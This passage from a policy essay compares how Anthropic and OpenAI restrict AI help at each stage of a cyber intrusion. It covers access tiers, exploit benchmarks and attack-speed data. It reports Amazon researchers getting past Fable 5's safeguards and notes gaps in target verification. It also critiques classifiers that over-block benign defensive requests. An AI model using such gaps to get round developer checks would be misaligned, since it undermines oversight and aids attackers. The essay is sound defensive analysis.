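| Privilege escalation | Yes | Yes | Only to prove a flaw | Known techniques |
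| Lateral movement | Within the agreed systems | Yes | No | Known techniques |
| Detection evasion | Sometimes; no log deletion without permission | Yes | No | Variations on known techniques |
| Command and control | Sometimes | Yes, shut down afterwards | No | Harmless imitation |
| Exfiltration | Often proof of access instead | Agreed data only | Minimum needed as proof | Dummy data |
| Final damage | No | No, stops short | No | Dummy files |

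### Few attackers by profession, many who use their results

The Bank of England drew its latest findings from 13 CBEST assessments in 2025. Testers used 469 tactics successfully, or about 36 per assessment. The Bank doesn't break this total down by step, so we can't tell how often testers needed each one. Its summary of the main techniques covers reconnaissance, initial access, persistence, privilege escalation, credential access, evasion and lateral movement, but not command and control, exfiltration or final damage. The Bank doesn't present the summary as complete, so testers may still have taken these steps, but the omission is consistent with the rules that keep tests from causing real harm.

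Under the DORA rules, an external red team for these exercises can have as few as three people: a manager with at least five years' experience and two testers with at least two years each. The team must also supply references from at least five earlier assignments. A firm that can't find suitable testers may hire some who don't meet these requirements if it manages the extra risk, so the Commission evidently expected some firms to struggle.

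By a rough calculation, this is probably a small part of defence. Three testers who each work for 12 weeks every three years contribute 36 weeks of labour. If the bank employs 30 people to monitor and repair its systems (an invented figure), they contribute 4,680 weeks over the same period, 130 times as much. Larger red teams, preparation time and ordinary penetration tests would narrow the gap, but they would have to add thousands of weeks to close it. This estimate is inferred from how firms organise testing, and a headcount of the profession would be better evidence. It also depends on what counts as offensive work. Detection engineers imitate attacks too, but mostly one technique at a time, with known methods and on machines they control.

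Many more people depend on what the testers find. The Bank of England addresses its report to everyone from board members to technical staff at every organisation in the financial sector, and follows each group of techniques with countermeasures. A bank that has never undergone a CBEST assessment can therefore fix weaknesses that testers found elsewhere. The detection firm's rule protects all its customers, including those who, like the joinery's owner, have probably never heard of ATT&CK.

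Most defenders want to understand an attack, recognise it in their records and repair the damage, and a model that never attacks a live system could help with all of that. The number of legitimate requests for help with a full intrusion (D in the earlier calculation) is therefore probably small. The benefit of fulfilling one (b) may be large, however, because a red team slowed down by a model's refusal finds fewer weaknesses for everyone else to fix. Red teams at banks are also comparatively easy to identify, since they have contracts, references and, under CBEST, accreditation from the Bank of England, although AI developers may ask for different credentials. A bounty hunter working alone has none of these, but seldom needs help with anything after exploitation.

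## Where do AI developers draw the lines today?

Anthropic and OpenAI publish rules on the cybersecurity work their models may do, and loosen those rules for users they have vetted. Anthropic lists techniques, so its rules are fairly easy to match to the steps of an intrusion. OpenAI mostly lists jobs, such as malware analysis or penetration testing, so readers have to work out which techniques each job includes.

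### Anthropic's four categories

Claude Fable 5 is open to all users, and safety classifiers check what they ask of it. Anthropic trains these classifiers to sort requests into four categories:

- Prohibited use includes destruction and extortion, sabotage of physical systems such as power and water, evasion of security tools, command and control, and moving stolen data out of its owner's control. It also includes developing or spreading malware, and attacks on the systems that route internet traffic.
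- High-risk dual use includes penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounties, along with exploitation, persistence, privilege escalation and lateral movement. Finding flaws that other widely available models can't find belongs here too.
- Low-risk dual use includes gathering public information about systems or people, scanning systems that anyone can reach, and finding flaws that other tools already find.
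- Benign use includes secure coding, installing fixes, reading logs, incident response, education, and taking malware apart to see how it works.

Anthropic intends to block the first two categories for every Fable 5 user. It acknowledges that security professionals do the work in the high-risk category every day, and that they differ from intruders in who they are and who authorised the work. It expects to keep blocking these requests until it has better ways to allow them only for users it knows are legitimate.

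Anthropic says it prohibits this group of skills because they help attackers far more than defenders. It admits that defenders regularly use some of them, such as evasion and exfiltration, but prohibits them anyway because they could do so much harm and appear frequently in real attacks.

That second argument is weaker than the first. If defenders use a skill regularly, the case for blocking it must depend on how much harm a model would add. Attackers' frequent use of a skill shows that they want it, but not that they need a model's help with it. Attackers who already evade detection routinely may gain little from Claude, in which case v in the earlier calculation would be low.

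Anthropic also blocks many requests that it considers acceptable. Its classifiers only let a request through if it looks very clearly safe, and Anthropic calls this extra blocking a "safety margin". The margin is larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, and includes a large fraction of low-risk requests and some benign ones. If the joinery's owner asks Fable 5 to scan the company's own login page, the classifiers might therefore block the request, even though Anthropic isn't much worried about such requests. Anthropic accepts these false alarms because a narrower margin would let more high-risk requests through.

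The categories also divide the detection engineer's work. Reading the records and looking for intruders are classed as benign, but the harmless test the engineer runs before writing the rule may imitate persistence, which is classed as high-risk. Fable 5 may therefore refuse to help with the test but help with the work that follows.

### Anthropic's three access tiers

Professionals who need more can apply for verified access to other Claude models. In July 2026 this access had a single level, which covered the Opus and Sonnet families. Under Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, approved users could do high-risk dual-use work but were still blocked from prohibited uses.

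In October, Anthropic replaced that level with three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models as covered, but not Fable.

Defense Access gives approved applicants help with incident response, malware analysis, detection engineering, and checking whether reported flaws are real. Security teams, open-source maintainers, bug bounty hunters and independent researchers can apply. An individual needs a paid plan and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its registration details and confirms that its staff need more than a password to log in. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days.

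Red Team Access opens authorised penetration testing, red teaming, adversary emulation, and the development of exploits and other offensive tools. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users each. A testing firm needs one outside credential, such as accreditation under the NCSC's CHECK scheme or a recent credit for finding a flaw in CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws. A smaller firm without one can instead show all of the following:

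- a business registration at least a year old;
- public information about its testing services;
- at least two testers with offensive security certificates;
- a statement of work, test report or client reference from the past year.

In-house red teams must document their organisation's security programme and their own skill. Every applicant for this tier must also confirm that it runs background checks, controls its staff's devices and limits outgoing network connections. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews.

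Specialized Access is for authorised tests of systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks, and for research into "the highest-severity techniques". It allows up to 25 users. Applicants must show that they are authorised to test such systems and describe the work they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Prohibiting requests with a stated malicious purpose does little by itself, because an attacker can leave the purpose out, as Linder and colleagues' experiment showed.

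The application process checks users much more thoroughly than their targets. In-house and government red teams confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic's list of evidence for testing firms includes neither that confirmation nor any check of individual targets. A dishonest employee at an approved firm could use the model to attack a network whose owner never agreed. Anthropic relies on monitoring to catch such cases, and requires users to let it retain their data unless their organisation has an exemption. Testers who follow PTES would need their client's consent to this data retention.

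Approval also covers only an organisation's own systems at first. A testing firm needs a second approval to use the model for clients, and the outside firm that monitors the joinery's records would need one too. The client may receive finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, but may not instruct the model or see its raw output.

### Skills that seem to have left the prohibited list

Red Team Access appears to permit several skills that Anthropic had prohibited. Fable 5's prohibited list includes evasion, command and control, malware development and the servers that support an attack. Red teams at banks need the first two. "Offensive tool development" is hard to separate from malware development, because a red team's remote-control program does much the same thing as a criminal's. If Anthropic means these words in their usual sense, it now lets checked professionals use skills it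 had prohibited for everyone.

Anthropic doesn't name evasion, command and control or exfiltration in any tier, so a red team can't tell before applying whether the model will help it get past a particular security product. Anthropic does list uses that are banned in every tier, but it presents the list as partial. The list leaves out log tampering, attacks on internet routing and mass exfiltration, which was one of Anthropic's two examples of prohibited use in July. Anthropic may now allow red teams to do these things, reserve them for Specialized Access or still block them for everyone.

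The comparison is also between different models, since Anthropic published the detailed list of prohibited skills for Fable 5, while the tiers apply to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet. In July it used the same two category names for Opus and Sonnet, which suggests similar lists, but it didn't publish the full list for either model on that page.

Malware analysis seems to have moved the other way. Fable 5's list classes it as benign, but an earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* warns that classifiers may interrupt it on the generally available models. It is now one of the jobs that Defense Access unlocks.

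Anthropic has also widened access to its Mythos models. In April, only about 40 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to release widely, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). By October, independent researchers with a passport and a paid plan could apply to use later Mythos models, but only for work that Defense Access covers.

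### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI began a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Users who verified their identity met fewer refusals on security work, and the software developer Willison (2026) noted that they could do this with a photo of a government ID. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) still ruled out data exfiltration, creating or deploying malware, and destructive or unauthorised testing.

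By May, OpenAI had two levels of access above the default. The first let verified users get a proof of concept for a published flaw so they could check that a fix worked in an authorised environment, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). OpenAI still blocked credential theft, stealth, persistence, malware deployment and the exploitation of other people's systems. The second level was a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to be more permissive and offered to a small group for authorised red teaming and penetration tests.

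In August, OpenAI turned these levels into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Each tier loosened a different kind of safeguard, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Blue removed the system-level safeguards that screened requests to the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model's training still led it to refuse some requests, such as testing a company's live systems. Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less often.

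GPT-6 Astra, released in September, led OpenAI to restrict access again. It was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, the company's highest cybersecurity rating. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI expected its safeguards to hinder defenders more than it ultimately wanted. It planned to let a small group of testers use the model for advanced security work first, and Blue users later.

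The default Astra model, available to everyone, can review code and fix flaws, but OpenAI said it would refuse to create proof-of-concept exploits, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). In tests reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the default model completed 2.4% of such requests, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue.

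Most Blue users can't get that second result today. Under the rules OpenAI had online at the end of November, GPT-6 Astra keeps its standard safeguards under Blue unless the user's organisation also has Red approval. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra has looser safeguards only under Red. Blue still reduces refusals on other models, including GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol. Blue users who need a proof of concept, but whose organisation lacks Red approval, therefore have to choose between an Astra model that will probably refuse and another model that probably won't.

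Red covers penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development and controlled vulnerability research, according to a slightly older and fuller version of OpenAI's rules. It requires stronger verification than Blue and, with occasional exceptions, is open only to organisations. Red organisations can use GPT-5.6 Cyber but need separate approval for its successor, which OpenAI announced in November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the successor as trained to stay within the scope researchers set. If that training works, it would address a problem that identity checks don't solve, since a verified tester's model can still act on a system the agreement doesn't cover.

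When OpenAI assesses an account as higher-risk, it can also switch Astra to a stricter setting that refuses most of the dual-use requests it would normally fulfil. Approved users' accounts are tempting targets because anyone who takes one over also gets its permissions. OpenAI plans for this threat, and individuals who want Blue now need a physical security key to log in.

OpenAI's abuse policy depends on authorisation rather than technique. It forbids users from compromising a system or doing dual-use work that is malicious, lacks permission or exceeds the permission given. This is close to how the law treats penetration testers, but a red team can't tell from the policy which requests the model will fulfil. OpenAI doesn't mention stealth or persistence in its description of Red, and it blocked both for ordinary verified users in May.

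### The rules side by side

The table below compares the two developers' rules by lifecycle step. "Named" means the developer lists the skill as permitted. "Implied" means the developer permits red teaming or penetration testing in general, which normally includes the step.

| Step | Claude Fable 5, all users | Anthropic's Red Team Access | OpenAI's ordinary verified users, February to May 2026 | OpenAI's Daybreak Red |
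|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Low-risk; often allowed | Implied | Not mentioned | Implied |
| Exploitation | High-risk; blocked | Named | Proofs of concept only, in authorised environments | Named |
| Persistence | High-risk; blocked | Implied | Blocked | Implied |
| Privilege escalation | High-risk; blocked | Implied | Credential theft blocked | Implied |
| Lateral movement | High-risk; blocked | Implied | Not mentioned | Implied |
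| Detection evasion | Prohibited | Implied | Blocked | Implied |
| Command and control | Prohibited | Implied | Not mentioned | Implied |
| Exfiltration | Prohibited for stolen data | Implied for agreed data | Blocked | Implied for agreed data |
| Final damage | Prohibited | Banned | Destructive testing blocked | Banned if unauthorised |

Both developers now draw the line for people they haven't checked at about the same place, before exploitation. They seem to allow professional red teams to do almost everything up to the final step of causing damage. But so many entries in the table are marked "implied" that a red team would have to try the models to find out what they allow.

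Fable 5 users get neither prohibited nor high-risk skills, so the distinction makes no difference to them. It matters when a developer decides which skills verification can unlock. In July, Anthropic did not let anyone unlock a prohibited skill through an ordinary application. Since October, the only skills that no professional can unlock appear to be the destructive and extortionate ones.

### Who is left out

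The idea of giving some users more access than others predates these programmes. In 2022, the researcher Toby Shevlane proposed "structured access", in which a developer keeps a model on its own servers and controls what people can do with it. *Asymmetry by Design*, published in 2025 by a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, applied similar reasoning to cybersecurity. It called for "differential access", in which developers manage who gets powerful cyber capabilities so that defenders benefit more than attackers.

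OpenAI and Anthropic began with different versions of this idea. OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (April 2026) that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to use objective criteria, such as identity checks, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. At the time, Anthropic was giving Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations. The two approaches have since become more similar, as Anthropic now takes applications from individuals and OpenAI reserves the loosest settings on its strongest models for approved organisations.

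Individuals lose most from OpenAI's change. A bounty hunter working alone can get Blue, but Blue doesn't loosen the restrictions on GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic offers the same person Defense Access, which covers validating a flaw but doesn't mention developing an exploit, and Anthropic doesn't explain where one ends and the other begins.

Small firms can replace the long list of evidence with one recent credit for finding a flaw, although this doesn't guarantee approval. A testing firm less than a year old can't use the alternative for smaller firms, so it needs one of the outside credentials that Anthropic accepts. Even an established firm of three people may find it burdensome to manage its devices, filter its network traffic and do background checks. OpenAI is offering defenders $1 billion in credits, according to its *Daybreak*. These lower the cost of using the models but don't help a firm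 that can't pass the checks.

Developers also consider where applicants are based and whom they serve. Anthropic looks at an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force it to give up its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI is restricting access in what it calls high-risk jurisdictions. An applicant can't tell from either description whether its own country would count against it. These concerns are reasonable, because a government that can seize a defender's account could use it for attacks. But a hospital in such a country faces the same ransomware gangs as one elsewhere, and these restrictions would leave it with weaker tools through no fault of its own.

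The US government helps review Specialized Access, so even if European regulators require a test of a payment system and approve the people who run it, American officials would help decide whether those testers get Claude's fullest assistance. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, including some outside the United States.

The developers' best argument for these exclusions is that they can't safely trust people they can't verify. If they approved everyone with a plausible story, they would also approve criminals who had invented one. The exclusions also don't affect most everyday defensive work. The joinery's owner can get help installing security fixes or setting up a firewall without approval.

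But a check may lose more of the model's benefit than the number of people excluded suggests. The earlier calculation assumed that a check that passes 80% of legitimate requests also preserves 80% of the benefit to defenders, or $200,000 of $250,000. This holds only if rejected users benefit as much from the model, on average, as accepted ones. Suppose instead that the 8,000 accepted requests come from well-equipped organisations that could get 60% of the benefit elsewhere, while the 2,000 rejected ones come from individuals and small firms that could get only 10% of it elsewhere. The check then preserves only $160,000 of the same $250,000 total, and at v = 0.5 its net value falls from $100,000 to $60,000.

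These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. Large firms can buy commercial tools and hire experienced testers, and they can also most easily produce certificates, audits and background checks. A developer that wants verified access to help defenders as a whole would therefore gain more from admitting a lone researcher with few alternatives than from admitting another well-funded team, provided it could check the researcher as reliably.

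## Do defenders need help with reconnaissance, vulnerability finding and exploitation?

Anthropic and OpenAI give unverified users some help with the early steps of an intrusion, but mostly don't help with exploitation. Models should handle some tasks within each step differently from others. For example, reconnaissance includes both listing a company's servers and compiling a file on its bookkeeper, and a proof of concept can range from code that causes a harmless crash to a nearly finished attack.

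### Reconnaissance of systems and of people

An organisation can't protect a server it has forgotten about, so security teams regularly examine their own networks from outside. Some companies do this for the whole internet. VulnCheck, which tracks the flaws that attackers use, also looks up which public machines still have them, according to its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

Criminals use the same kind of service. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign that one person began on 31 August 2026 with a few hundred AI agents. The agents took a list of targets from an internet scanning service, attacked a print-management program that schools and offices use, and broke into 395 organisations in 48 countries. A model that refused to scan for targets would have changed nothing, because the list already existed.

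This seems to conflict with the DeepMind survey, which found reconnaissance resource-intensive. But many of the attacks it covered were on carefully chosen victims, and most of the resources probably went into learning things about those victims that scans don't reveal. A model may therefore help more when it pieces together scattered facts about one organisation, especially about the people who work there.

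Anthropic lists identifying "systems, networks, or people" as a single low-risk entry. It would be better to separate them. The joinery's owner may want to know whether the company's job advertisements reveal which log-in product it uses, or how many staff email addresses are public. Neither question requires a file on the bookkeeper's family, habits and friends. That file would help someone write the bookkeeper a convincing false message. Compiling forty such files by hand might take days, so a model would save an attacker a lot of work.

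Some red teams need detailed profiles of named employees, because their contracts allow them to deceive staff. Bug bounties commonly rule this out. Consent is also harder to establish, since an employer can authorise a test of its servers but can't consent on an employee's behalf to an investigation of their private life. Models should therefore help anyone map systems, but ask for evidence of an authorised test before they profile named employees in depth. People have ordinary reasons to look someone up, such as checking a supplier before paying an invoice, so this requirement shouldn't cover every question about a person.

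### Why disclosure is held to favour defenders

Someone who finds a flaw can report it to the product's maker, who can release a fix to all users. An attacker who reads the same report still has to write an exploit and find victims who haven't installed the fix. Anthropic cites a long-held view among security specialists that defenders therefore gain more from responsible disclosure than attackers do. It notes that the US government agrees in the vast majority of cases.

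By convention, someone who finds a flaw gives the software's maker up to 90 days to release a fix before going public. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security researcher Himanshu Anand disputes the assumptions behind this convention, including that the finder is probably the only person who has noticed the flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer who knew only roughly what a flaw was about, but whose AI agents found it before the public fix was available. In October, details of two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, leaked before the fix. Ezra and Zhang report that attackers were trying them on Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the fix came out.

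These cases weaken the argument for keeping flaws secret for long. They also support letting defenders search for flaws, because if attackers can find one from a rumour, the product's maker needs to find it sooner.

So far, attackers don't seem unusually likely to exploit published flaws that were found with AI's help. VulnCheck identified 1,061 of these flaws and confirmed that attackers had used 14, or 1.3%. By comparison, the number of flaws newly exploited in the first half of 2026 was 1.4% of the number newly published. The 1.3% could still rise, because evidence of an attack often appears long after a flaw is published.

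However, finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings from Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations early access to its Mythos models. VulnCheck could trace only 126 of them to published entries in the CVE catalogue. It also counted more than 150 findings that were still unpublished after the deadline in Anthropic's disclosure policy. Checking and repairing flaws now seems to limit defenders more than finding them does.

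### The exception for flaws that are hard to find

Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding very complex security flaws that usually only top experts can identify, and flaws that other widely available models can't find. If many models can find a flaw, Anthropic would rather let Fable 5 find and fix it too.

In the earlier calculation, v is the share of harm that attackers couldn't cause without the model, and this rule restricts help when v is high. But u, the equivalent share for defenders, tends to be high in the same cases. If no other model can find a flaw, the people who maintain the software can't find it with another model either. The rule therefore withholds help where both attackers and defenders would gain most from it.

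Timing is the better justification. An attacker can use a new flaw at once, whereas a maintainer has to write a fix and wait for users to install it, so it makes sense to let maintainers search first. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes Project Glasswing as giving defenders time to make repairs before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. But this head start is temporary, so the rule has to relax as rivals catch up.

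The rule was tested in June 2026, when Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several flaws and demonstrate how to exploit one. The US government responded by restricting exports of the model, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

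Finding these flaws should have been acceptable under the rule as Anthropic later described it, and Anthropic called the behaviour routine defensive work. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and admitted that this classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic had reasons to be cautious, since it wanted to restore access and the technique had got past its safeguards. But the incident shows that a developer doesn't necessarily base what it blocks on evidence about what rivals can do.

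The rule is also hard to apply to individual requests. Anthropic could compare models after the Amazon report because it knew which flaws to look for. A classifier usually has to judge a request before the model has found anything, and a request to review code looks the same whether the code contains a textbook mistake or a flaw that experts have missed for ten years. The developer could screen the answer instead, but it can't run every rival model on every user's code for comparison.

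The flaws that a rival model can find also depend on who is using it. The security consultancy NCC Group argues in *Moving beyond Mythos* that most of the value comes from the system that experts build around a model, including an open-weight one. A skilled team could therefore find flaws with a model that seems unable to find them in a simple test.

A developer could apply the rule to a whole model rather than to each request. It could regularly test rival models, equipped with good supporting software, on a sample of recently discovered flaws, and remove the restriction once those models find most of the flaws. Until then, it could let verified maintainers search for hard flaws. It would have to check the maintainers themselves, because anyone can paste in open-source code without being its maintainer. The restriction might not last long, because open-weight models may catch up within months,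 as they did with exploit writing.

### From a flaw to a working attack

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from a flaw to an attack into three stages and illustrates them with an old flaw in PHP. The first stage, security analysis, explains that PHP handled certain errors badly and could write data outside the memory set aside for it. The second, a proof of concept, makes PHP crash. The third, an exploit, gives the attacker control of a server that runs PHP.

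The middle stage is the hardest to judge, because some proofs of concept are much closer to an attack than others. Saebo and colleagues created the Task Weaponization Score to rate how much work would remain after a model supplied a correct and minimal proof of concept. The score has four levels, and the last column of the table shows how many of their 430 tasks fell into each.

| Level | What the proof of concept provides | Who could turn it into an attack | Example | Tasks |
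|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evidence that the flaw exists and is reachable | An expert exploit developer | A crash in a text editor | 99 |
| 2 | A limited effect that the attacker controls | A seasoned vulnerability researcher | Possible memory corruption in a browser | 58 |
| 3 | A dangerous capability that still needs adapting | An experienced offensive security engineer | Making a server contact a company's internal services | 80 |
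| 4 | Unauthorised access or a similar result, if necessary after trivial changes | A competent engineer or even a basic operator | Running the attacker's commands on a server | 193 |

The score differs from ordinary severity ratings, which describe the damage a flaw could cause. A very serious flaw can have a level 1 proof of concept if turning the crash into an attack would take major new research. Saebo and colleagues told the raters to ignore the user's stated purpose. In their main analysis, they treat levels 1 and 2 as safe and levels 3 and 4 as risky, but a developer could choose another threshold.

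Three security experts rated each task. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.615, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Pairs of experts gave a task the same level in 52.5% of comparisons, and put it on the same side of the line between levels 2 and 3 in 82.4%. The ratings are therefore more reliable for showing which side of that line a task falls on than for showing its exact level.

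To test whether the levels match real danger, Saebo and colleagues asked two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 and MiMo V2.6 Pro, to write exploits. The models attempted each task with and without a working proof of concept. The last column below is a rough estimate, derived from the results, of the extra successes with a proof of concept as a share of all successes with one.

| Level | Model | Exploits without the proof of concept | Exploits with it | Share of successes that depended on it |
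|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | DeepSeek | 14 of 24 | 17 of 24 | 18% |
| 3 | MiMo | 11 of 24 | 18 of 24 | 39% |
| 4 | DeepSeek | 15 of 27 | 26 of 27 | 42% |
| 4 | MiMo | 21 of 27 | 26 of 27 | 19% |

At both levels, the proof of concept also greatly reduced the text the models had to process. At level 1, neither model succeeded on nine tasks that Saebo and colleagues added for this experiment. They conclude that the danger rises sharply between levels 2 and 3.

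The last column is a crude measure of v for an attacker who already has one of these models. It suggests that a proof of concept from a stronger model would make a real difference, but the attacker would often succeed without it. The samples are small, and DeepSeek's gain of three tasks at level 3 could be due to chance. An attacker who spent more on each attempt might also need less help. The results support a restriction at levels 3 and 4, but they don't show that it would stop most attackers.

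Other experiments confirm that producing a crash is much easier than producing an exploit. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) gave Anthropic's models recent security fixes for Firefox and the core of Windows. The models had to work out what each fix repaired, trigger the flaw in the old version, and then exploit it. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) set a similar test with 100 flaws in widely used programs, but withheld the source code and any description of the flaws. Both groups turned off the models' safeguards.

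| Test | Model | Flaws | Reproduced | Exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | 14 | 8 |
| Firefox | Claude Opus 4.8 | 18 | 11 | 2 |
| Windows | Claude Mythos Preview | 21 | 18 | 8 |
| Windows | Claude Opus 4.8 | 21 | 15 | 0 |
| CyberBinGym | GPT-5.6 | 100 | 88 | 20 |
| CyberBinGym | Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 85 | 6 |
| CyberBinGym | Kimi K3 | 100 | 64 | 0 |

Many models, including the Chinese model Kimi K3, can thus reproduce a flaw, but few of those tested could reliably exploit one. Real systems may be even harder to exploit. When Wijayadi and colleagues switched on standard protections, GPT-5.6 could exploit only two of the 20 programs it had exploited without them. None of these tests included the more capable GPT-6 Astra, so the gap between reproducing and exploiting flaws is probably narrower for the strongest models.

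### Why a defender might need an exploit

A list of possible flaws isn't much use until someone has checked it. Sims warns in *AI Can Find Bugs, But Human Knowledge Still Proves Them* that AI tools can produce polished reports, with severity ratings, that don't amount to evidence. A security team that tries to fix everything on an unchecked list may spend its time on flaws that no attacker could use.

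According to teiss' *How vulnerability validation is resisting commoditisation*, checking a flaw means finding out whether an attacker can reach it in a particular installation, whether they can trigger it there, and whether triggering it does serious damage. A level 1 proof of concept can answer the first two questions. The third may require an exploit, because a crash doesn't show whether an attacker could have taken control.

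Without that evidence, even experienced companies misjudge flaws. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Xiao and colleagues' test as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview reproduced 13 of those 14, and gained full control of the machine through one that Microsoft had rated "unlikely". In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) used publicly available models to build exploits for 17 flaws in Android phones, starting from fixes already published for Linux, on which Android is based. Only three of the 17 appeared in Android's security bulletins during the study. Shehada and Qian suggest that maintainers could use the same method to find out quickly which flaws matter.

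Defenders also need to confirm that a repair works. In *When Discovery Is Cheap, Validation Is Priceless for Reducing Risk*, the bug bounty company HackerOne recommends retesting to make sure the hole is closed, "not just patched at the surface". For many flaws, a harmless proof of concept is enough for this test. Xiao and colleagues accepted a crash as genuine only if it happened in the old version and not in the repaired one, and a maintainer can use the same comparison to test a fix.

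Full exploits therefore help defenders in fewer situations than proofs of concept do. They help most when a team has to rank many flaws by the damage they could do, or can't install a fix soon and needs to know whether its other protections would hold. Owners of medical devices and industrial control systems are often in the second situation, because they can update this equipment only at fixed times. The joinery needs none of this, because its owner can look up the version number of the log-in product and install the update.

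### How quickly attackers use published flaws

Attackers can study a security fix to learn what was wrong with the old version and build an exploit for it. In a smaller test of 20 programs by Wijayadi and colleagues, GPT-5.6 exploited 10% when given only the vulnerable version and 25% when also given the repaired one. Building an exploit from a fix used to take specialists weeks. According to Xiao and colleagues, the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's fix, and attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of the 25 flaws in a 2020 analysis.

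Mythos Preview wrote its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour. Its eight Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each, and it would have finished them before Microsoft's managed update service delivered the fix to any device. Shehada and Qian's exploits took a median of 14.3 hours of agent work and cost a median of $321. For the flaws that Google fixed on its Pixel phones during the study, the fix reached the phones a median of 181 days after it was published for Linux, about 300 times as long as a typical exploit took to build.

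These experiments show what models can do in a laboratory. Data from real attacks are less consistent, partly because companies measure different things:

| Who measured it | Finding |
|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Attackers exploited 91% of flaws with public proof-of-concept code within 48 hours, and the fastest case took 35 minutes |
| Rapid7 | 71% of exploitation started within a week of disclosure |
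| VulnCheck | The median time from a flaw's publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026 |
| Google | The mean time to exploit a flaw fell to an estimated seven days before the fix |

The first figure comes from *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes* (Lagonsin, 2026). It presumably covers only flaws that attackers eventually exploited, since attackers never use most published flaws. The second comes from *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026). VulnCheck's median is much longer because it includes flaws that attackers first used years after publication.

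The negative figure in Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) means that attackers often exploit flaws before a fix exists, so they can't have learned about those flaws from the fix. It is evidence that attacks are fast, but not that attackers turn fixes into exploits.

VulnCheck also offers some evidence against the most alarming interpretation, since as of mid-2026 AI had not visibly increased the number of flaws that attackers exploited early. In the first half of 2026, attackers began exploiting roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, about as many as in comparable periods of 2024 and 2025, although the number of published flaws had grown sharply. The share that attackers exploited by the day of publication fell from 28.93% to 23.43%.

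The August attack on the print-management program shows how that could change. The agents wrote exploits for two flaws that had been public for four days, and broke into their first victim less than four hours after starting work. The next morning, they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. Defenders can rarely react that fast. The credit rating company Moody's found that organisations take a median of 87 days to repair flaws that attackers are known to exploit (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). The US agency CISA now recommends repairing the most dangerous of these flaws within three days.

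An exploit for a newly published flaw is most valuable to attackers in the first days and weeks, when few organisations have installed the fix. Most defenders don't need the exploit then, because they can install the fix without it.

### Where the balance changes

Proofs of concept help defenders more than attackers up to about the line between levels 2 and 3. Below that line, they let defenders confirm a flaw and test a repair, but leave attackers with the hardest work still to do. Kimi K3 reproduced 64 of 100 flaws without source code and exploited none, so refusing at this stage would deny attackers little. Still, Xiao and colleagues call reproducing a flaw one of the hardest steps in building an exploit, which is a reason for caution. Models should analyse flaws and write level 1 and 2 proofs of concept for everyone, with monitoring. Current models seldom distinguish these levels from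 higher ones, and most of the closed models that Saebo and colleagues tested refused proofs of concept at every level.

From level 3 up, the model supplies something that a less skilled person can turn into an attack, so the developer should verify the user first. Exploits for new flaws call for more caution, so a developer could reserve them for organisations that can explain why they can't install the fix, such as a hospital whose equipment has to keep running.

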